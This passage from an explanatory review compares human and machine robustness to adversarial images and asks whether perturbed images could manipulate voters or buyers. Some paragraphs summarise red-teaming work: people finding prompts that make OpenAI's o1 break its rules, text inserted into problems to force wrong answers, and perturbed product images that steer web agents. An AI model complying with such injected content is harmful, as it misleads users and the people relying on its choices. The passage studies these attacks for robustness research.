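Even a test with only transferred attacks favours people, because one network usually resembles another more than it resembles a brain. Some of the human advantage may come from this difference rather than general resistance. When Gaziv and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had to be only about twice as large to affect people as to affect a second network with the same design and training.

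### Is there a mechanism to copy?

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the argument from human robustness in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. Gap junctions are small channels that carry current between neighbouring cells, and in the retina they smooth the image. The researchers simulated a grid of cells joined by gap junctions, one cell for each pixel, for 300 milliseconds per picture, then used each cell's peak voltage as the input to a network.

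The researchers tested three networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. Under a gradient attack with many steps, accuracy was 44% to 68% with the retinal filter, but only about 10% when they cleaned up the pictures with JPEG compression or by reducing the number of brightness levels.

Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network so that they could compute the gradient through it as well. Attacks that used this gradient succeeded, and the filter's protection disappeared. The researchers conclude that the filter probably hides the true gradient, and suggest that the visual system benefits in the same way because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker with an accurate model of the retina could compute the gradient without those signals, as the researchers did with their filter.

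Guo and colleagues' recordings give another reason to doubt that copying the responses of single neurons in the brain would be enough to make a network robust. The macaque sites were no more robust than the corresponding units in adversarially trained networks.

If people are more robust, several things could explain it. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people learn from much richer experience than a collection of labelled photographs, and use vision for many purposes besides naming things. People also represent three-dimensional scenes made up of separate objects, and the visual cortex has feedback connections. The researchers cite studies in which making networks more like people in each of these ways made them more robust, for example by training them on more images or on several tasks at once.

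Such a result identifies something that helps a network, but something else may protect people. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary. They add that the distinction between networks with and without feedback is less clear than it seems, because a network that runs its feedback loops for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper network without loops.

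### Performance and competence

How people and machines take a test can also make them look more different than they are. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does on a particular occasion, when limits on memory, attention or movement may interfere.

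For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expect things to fall. In other cases the competence is missing. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one sign language. It learned some signs but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. His example of the first is the blurring layer that Elsayed and colleagues placed in front of their networks. He takes the resulting effect on people as a sign that some of the apparent difference between people and machines came from the eye. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the same team's later work left the layer's contribution in doubt.

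When a perturbation is too small for an ordinary display to show, as in the panda picture, a person who still recognises the picture has not resisted the perturbation.

For robustness, it matters whether a researcher wants to measure performance or competence. Whether people still call a perturbed cat a cat is a question about performance, which is usually what counts for security. Eyesight too blurry to pick up a perturbation protects a person as well as clever processing would. The paired comparisons were better suited to testing competence, meaning whether people respond to any of the same features as a network.

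The choice of test images can create a difference between people and machines, as an example from Funke and colleagues shows. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs to the smallest size at which people could still recognise them. A slight further reduction lowered people's recognition rate by 71 percentage points, but machines' by only 14. When Funke and colleagues instead let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, a slight reduction lowered its probability for the correct class by 99 points. Experiments with adversarial perturbations have the opposite problem, since researchers choose the images that are worst for networks and then show them to people.

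Funke and colleagues also overturned one of Firestone's examples. Nine convolutional networks had failed to judge whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone had argued that this reflected a deep difference between humans and machines because no unfair limit seemed to explain it. They took a larger network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on 28,000 pictures of shapes, and it did well. Even in a fair test, failure by some networks is weak evidence about what machines in general can do.

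### Conditions for a fair comparison

To find out whether people are more robust than a particular network, researchers would need at least the following:

- Equal access for the attacker. The simplest way would be to attack both through their answers alone. The attacker would get the same number of answers from each, fit a model to them and compute perturbations on that model. The network would return only its choice, without probabilities.
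- Matched time. An ordinary network has no equivalent of viewing time, so there is no natural exchange rate between seconds of looking and computing steps. Researchers could vary both and report the whole range of results.
- The same answer options. A network with 1,000 labels can't answer "a blurry cat" or "I can't tell", and a person who can will seem more sensible.
- A stated standard of truth. A large perturbation can change what a picture shows, so researchers must say whether the right answer is the original label, what unhurried viewers see, or what the camera photographed.
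- Perturbations judged by visibility as well as size. Two perturbations with the same ε can differ in how easily people notice them, and a noticeable one gives people a chance to discount it.

None of the experiments on people described so far meets all of these conditions. Equal access would probably change the results most. A network would be much harder to fool if an attacker could query it only a few tens of thousands of times, and saw only a single choice each time, than if the attacker could calculate its gradient.

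Researchers also need to measure people's accuracy on unperturbed pictures instead of assuming it is perfect. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". In a small pilot in Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), people correctly named only 85% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, while the study's network was 93.5% accurate on the test set.

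### How robust machines are now

Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 network that classifies 83.9% of unperturbed ImageNet images correctly, and 71% under attack at ε = 4. Its developers scaled up adversarial training to about 5 billion examples and a network with about 1 billion parameters. The attack lowered its accuracy by about 13 percentage points, or roughly 15% of the images it would otherwise have got right. The network is much more robust than standard ones, but ε = 4 is a small perturbation that people often overlook.

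The strongest network described earlier classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at ε = 8. Leaving out the 727 pictures that its developers judged invalid would raise the figure to at most about 79%, so redrawn or ruined pictures explain only some of the failures. Large commercial models are also vulnerable, as the transferred attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

Machines do much better on distorted images when the distortions aren't designed by an attacker. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that were unlikely to appear in training data, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers, each at five levels of strength. In a laboratory, 19 people saw pictures for 2.5 seconds each and chose among 16 classes. The researchers compared their 11,400 answers with those of a large set of vision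 models.

For three of the distortions (mosaic tiles, shifted colour bands and bent vertical lines), the best model and the best person did about equally well, although people were better than every model at the strongest level of the vertical lines. The best model was far ahead with stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Comparing only the best on each side might favour the models, since there were more of them than participants. It would also favour people if each person's 600 answers were spread evenly, because each score for a given distortion and strength would then be based on only 20 answers, and picking the best of 19 such scores would partly select for luck.

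The models and people still made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how often two observers go wrong on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Values for people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Robustness to distortion also differs from robustness to attack. A distortion is the same kind of change for every viewer, whereas an attacker looks for the change that most harms one particular network. Models can therefore be better than people at recognising a cat under stickers and still misclassify one after a change that people barely notice.

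Borji reversed the ordinary attack by making large, obvious changes to a picture while keeping the network's answer the same. His method sets a minimum L2 size for the perturbation and uses the gradient to keep the probability of the original class high. Five people then classified CIFAR-10 pictures altered either this way or with random noise of the same size, and they could answer "cannot tell".

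| L2 size | Network | People, computed perturbation | People, random noise | "Cannot tell", computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% | 83% |

On these tiny pictures, a perturbation with an L2 size of 16 changes each value by about 74 levels on average, and the object turns into coloured noise. The network still gives the original label with almost complete confidence. The figures for people are very rough, since the 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12, but the overall fall is too large to be explained by the small sample.

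The table makes the comparison look fairer than it is. Only people could answer "cannot tell". If they had guessed among the ten classes instead, their accuracy in the last row would have been about 16%. The attacker also had the network's gradient, but no such information about people. A second network, which the attack did not use, recognised 49% of the pictures at the largest size. Comparing people with this network is fairer and reduces the gap from 92 points to about 33, after allowing for guessing.

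Borji also reports that adversarial training gave no protection, and that robustness to small perturbations had a correlation of about zero with resistance to these large ones. The correlation means little, because the attack succeeded almost every time on every network, so the networks barely differed in resistance. It's also unsurprising that training against small perturbations doesn't help with changes this large. Still, the study shows a gap in the usual tests, which measure whether a network keeps its answer when the picture hardly changes. A network could score perfectly on them and still confidently name objects in pictures that nobody can recognise.

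### Whether more computing time helps

People name perturbed pictures more accurately when they can look for longer, so extra computing time might help machines too. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with early versions of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering. An attacker might, for instance, insert text into an arithmetic problem to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In many text tasks, attacks succeeded less often the longer the model reasoned, and in some cases almost never.

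The researchers also asked 40 people to find prompts that would make the model break its rules. These attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning didn't help in some tests where the rules were ambiguous, because the attacker could find a wording that didn't clearly break them.

For images, the team gave a version of o1 the pictures perturbed to fool Bard, along with the list of possible classes. The model classified more of the pictures correctly when it reasoned for longer. But its accuracy also rose on the unperturbed originals, so it may just have become better at recognising pictures. The experiments on people's viewing time have the same ambiguity. The pictures given to o1 were also a fixed set that wasn't designed to fool it, so an attacker who computed new perturbations against the model at its longest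 reasoning time might do much better.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning can make smaller, public models more robust. But when the intermediate steps were accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, plausibly because each additional step is another place where the model might produce what the attacker wants, even if its final answer is harmless.

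*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation for reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most, and making the base model more robust increased the benefit. On this account, extra reasoning supplements adversarial training but can't replace it. If a model's early processing has already represented a cat as something dog-like, further reasoning may not be enough for the model to recognize the cat.

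Thinking for longer also differs from looking for longer. A person who keeps looking at a picture collects more evidence from it, but a model that converts the picture into numbers once and then reasons in words does not. Such a model is more like Elsayed and colleagues' participants, who had two seconds to think about a picture that had already disappeared. A model that can zoom in or examine the picture again would be more like a person with unlimited viewing time.

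## Whether such images could be used to influence people

Both of the main papers on human bias mention altering a politician's photograph. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues warned that someone might do this to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy and so affect an election. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues thought an attack might make the politician look more like a cat or a dog, but left open whether it could target something like trustworthiness, and they had not tested any practical effects. They were still concerned because networks generate perturbations automatically, so an effect too weak to matter for one person could reach a very large number of people, who might mistake the perturbation for noise.

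They compare this with priming, in which something a person has seen affects a later judgement without the person knowing why. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce several well-known priming effects, so the comparison doesn't add much support.

In his December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said that one of his largest medium-term fears about AI is that it will allow targeted manipulation of people. He sometimes finds that he has scrolled through Twitter for two hours, and Twitter only rearranges existing content. He doubts that he could resist video, sound and text generated live for him from his online history. He sees adversarial perturbations as a sign that such precise control of a neural system may be possible.

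The two worries need different evidence. The politician's photograph is a threat only if small perturbations affect impressions and decisions outside the laboratory. Sohl-Dickstein's fear doesn't depend on that, since a system that generates content for one person can make changes of any size and learn from that person's reactions. A two-point bias towards "cat" is weak evidence that such a system could control people. Gaziv and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed most people's answers in their animal task with larger perturbations and later steered the activity of groups of macaque neurons. But their results are about what people and monkeys see in a picture, which is very different from what people buy or believe.

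### From objects to impressions of people

To change how trustworthy a face looks, an attacker could replace the image classifier with a network that predicts how trustworthy people will find the face, then follow the gradient of its prediction. Such networks exist, but they are trained on the first impressions of a fairly small group of raters, because there are no correct answers to train them on. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier networks that explained 43% of the variance in trustworthiness ratings and 51% in dominance ratings.

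Roygaga and colleagues used networks of this kind to edit faces. Their system redraws a face to raise or lower its predicted rating by a chosen amount, with a penalty for changes that make the person harder to recognise. They report that the edits were consistent with people's judgements. An automated system can therefore target a trait, but these edits are visible and can alter features such as apparent age or facial hair, so they don't show that a perturbation of a few pixel levels would work.

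Judging facial expressions falls between recognising objects and judging traits. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated faces that a network found hard to place between two emotions, such as anger and fear. People saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose one of six emotions. The researchers kept the data of 66 of the 100 participants, who gave 22,450 answers about 1,678 images. For nearly 80% of the images, the two intended emotions together received more than 60% of the answers, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. But an ordinary angry face would also pass this test if anger was one of the two emotions. The result is therefore better evidence that the system can generate recognisable expressions than that it can change which emotion people see.

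In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing attractive AI-generated faces affects hiring decisions. They first had 550 US adults rate the attractiveness of faces from 23 image generators. Each generator's faces averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher than photographs of real people on a seven-point scale, although the prompts never mentioned attractiveness. In a hiring simulation, another 570 adults then saw job candidates with unaltered photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. Everyone also judged an identical set of candidates with photographs of real people. Those who had seen the AI-generated faces rated these candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and were less likely to advance them to an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

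So images can change how much people trust a stranger and what they decide about them. But the influence in this experiment came from seeing other, very attractive faces, and nobody had altered the photographs of the candidates who lost out.

Someone who needs a trustworthy face for an invented person may be able to use a generated one instead of altering a photograph. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a large study in which people could not tell generated portraits from photographs and rated the generated ones as more trustworthy. This is more useful to a fraudster than to a campaign with a real candidate.

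### From a forced choice to a free one

Participants in the paired experiments had to choose between two versions of a picture, whereas a voter usually sees only one version and knows other things about the candidate. At the 52% rate measured for ε = 2, the targeted version would get about 520,000 of a million forced choices, 20,000 more than without the perturbation. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but the figure applies only when nothing stronger determines the choice.

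The model of noisy comparisons introduced earlier shows how quickly the number falls. A rate of 52% corresponds to a shift of 0.05 standard deviations of the noise. If the other option already has a lead, the same shift changes fewer choices:

| Lead of the other option (standard deviations) | Share choosing the targeted option without a perturbation | Extra choices per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20,000 |
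| 1 | 15.9% | 12,400 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2,800 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 240 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 7 |

If 5% of a million choices are evenly balanced and the other option leads by four standard deviations in the rest, the perturbation changes about 1,000 choices. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that a perturbation can shift trust in a politician as much as it shifts how cat-like an omelette looks, and that one perturbed picture has as much effect as a pair perturbed in opposite directions. With the larger perturbations, which biased people about 57% of the time, the figure in the first row would be about 70,000, but more people would notice the alteration.

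A large online platform would have an advantage over laboratories, because it could show different versions of a picture to different users and count their responses. If about half of users respond to the original, roughly 5,000 people per version are enough for a difference of two percentage points to reach twice its standard error. The platform could then keep whatever worked, without relying on perturbations to transfer from neural networks to people. The 1.6 million answers estimated earlier for combining 1,000 patterns into an effective perturbation would be hard for a laboratory to collect, but much easier for a company with hundreds of millions of users. This would be closer to what Sohl-Dickstein fears, since the feedback would come from people.

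### From a controlled display to a phone

Veerabadran and colleagues required participants in the untimed experiments to use a computer rather than a mobile device. They designed their perturbations to survive some rescaling, but did not design them to survive compression, which discards fine detail. Shrinking a picture for a small screen also averages neighbouring pixels, which removes patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next but preserves broader ones. If compression and shrinking together removed half of the influence at ε = 2, the rate would fall from 52% to 51%.

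Perturbations can still fool machines after considerable image processing. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), perturbations of ε = 8 changed how commercial AI models described photographs, even after the images were cropped and reduced to a lower resolution. Elsayed and colleagues cite work by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues in which perturbed images still fooled networks after being photographed under real lighting. A network that responds strongly to a perturbation can lose much of the signal and still make the mistake, but perturbations of ε = 2 have very little influence on people to begin with.

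People scrolling on a phone probably also pay less attention than the participants did, which would weaken the effect. But a quick glance gives the evidence for the original class less time to build up, which could strengthen it. It's unclear which matters more, but an experiment with compressed pictures on participants' own phones could test this.

The web-agent study also suggests an easier way to influence what people buy. Some people let AI agents search and choose products for them, and a perturbed product picture could change how an agent ranks the options. An attacker would probably do better to target the agent, since these perturbations influence networks much more than people.

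### Visible edits are much stronger

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested visible edits on AI models and people. The researchers started with 100 images for each of four tasks: choosing products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An image-editing model first followed a simple instruction to make each picture more appealing. The researchers then improved the edits over many rounds, using an AI model as the judge, while trying to keep the product, building or person recognisably the same.

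In experiments with 154 people, participants chose the original images in about 30% of the comparisons that included them, and the final versions in 62% to 68% of theirs. Originals were compared only with edited images, so participants chose the edited image in about 70% of those comparisons. That is 20 percentage points above an even split, ten times the shift at ε = 2. In a million evenly balanced choices, a shift of this size would give the favored option 200,000 extra choices, compared with 20,000 at ε = 2.

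Most of the gain came from the first, simple instruction. Only one of the three optimisation methods produced a significant further increase in people's choices in the later rounds. So anyone with an ordinary image editor can get most of this influence without attacking a neural network.

The comparison with perturbations is rough, because people in this study chose what they preferred rather than which omelette looked more like a cat, although the choice was still forced. Some edits also added things people might reasonably want, such as better furniture in a hotel room or formal clothes on a job candidate. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could justify some of the shift.

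A campaign can also just choose a different photograph. Roygaga and colleagues point out that the same person's face can give different impressions depending on expression, pose and gaze direction. Choosing a flattering or unflattering picture is free and doesn't require a model of human vision.

The main advantage of a small perturbation is that it is hard to see. Viewers can object to a retouched portrait if they notice the retouching, but most people miss a change of two levels in a single picture. Hiding a change is of little use, however, if it has almost no effect.

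Cherep and colleagues also tried a defence in which an AI model evened out irrelevant differences between two pictures before anyone compared them. After three passes, people chose the optimised version less often. The defence also reduced, but did not remove, the AI models' preference for optimised pictures.

### Using perturbations to teach

The same techniques can help people recognise images. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used adversarially trained networks to compute perturbations that raise the score of the correct class, whereas attacks usually lower it. In one test, 62 people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 kinds of animal. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% on pictures perturbed with an L2 budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast, colour or lighting had no significant effect, although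 they changed the pixels more.

The researchers then taught beginners to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign from precancerous colon tissue. Each beginner trained on 128 pictures and saw the correct answer after each one. For the L-WISE group, the perturbations started at an L2 size of 8, an average change of about 5 brightness levels per pixel in a 224-by-224-pixel image. They halved with each block of 16 pictures and stopped after the sixth block. The network also selected easier pictures for this group's early blocks. Everyone then took a test on 40 new, unaltered pictures.

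The L-WISE groups did better in all three tasks. Their margin above chance was 58% larger than the control group's for moths, 72% larger for skin lesions and 33% larger for colon tissue, and they finished training 20% to 23% sooner. For the first two tasks, Talbot and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
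| Ordinary pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Perturbations that fade | 58% | 45% |
| The same perturbations in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| The same easy pictures in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (fading perturbations and easy pictures first) | 60% | 47% |

Chance is 25% in both tasks. Most groups had only about 30 people, and the full method was not significantly better than fading perturbations alone.

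Perturbing pictures during training changed how people later judged other, unaltered pictures, an effect that none of the experiments on bias had tested. But these people wanted to learn, had no earlier opinion about the categories, and saw the correct answer every time. Changing a view that someone already holds is likely to be harder.

A method like this could also accidentally teach people the wrong thing. The skin-lesion pictures mostly showed pale skin, so the perturbations might exaggerate how melanoma looks on pale skin and leave learners worse at recognising it on darker skin. With large perturbations, harmless moles also tended to become similar smooth blobs, which hid how varied real moles are. Talbot and colleagues want researchers to investigate these problems before anyone uses the method in medical training.

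### Images designed to divide observers

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, tried to make two people see different things in the same picture. They first used an image generator to make handwritten digits that one or two neural networks placed between two classes, such as 3 and 5. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images.

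They used these answers to adjust networks to people in general, and then to each participant. The general adjustment improved predictions of people's answers to the ambiguous digits by about 20 percentage points. The individual adjustment added about 5 more points and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants.

The researchers then tested 18 new people in the laboratory, in groups of three, and paired each person with the other two in the group. Everyone first judged 500 digits, and the researchers adjusted a network to each person's answers. For each of the 18 pairs, they generated about 180 new digits that one person's network classified as, say, a 3 and the other's as a 5.

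The share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points from the first round. Among those images, the share on which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. Both increases were statistically significant. The method therefore improved more at predicting which digit each person would see than at creating disagreement.

This is a small-scale version of the personal targeting that Sohl-Dickstein fears, and 500 answers from each person were enough for a measurable gain. But the pictures were ambiguous digits only 28 pixels square, so people had no strong initial preference for either answer. Wei and colleagues also generated ambiguous natural pictures, and adjusting a network to individuals improved its predictions for those pictures by about 2 points. They do not report using them to push pairs of people towards different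 answers.
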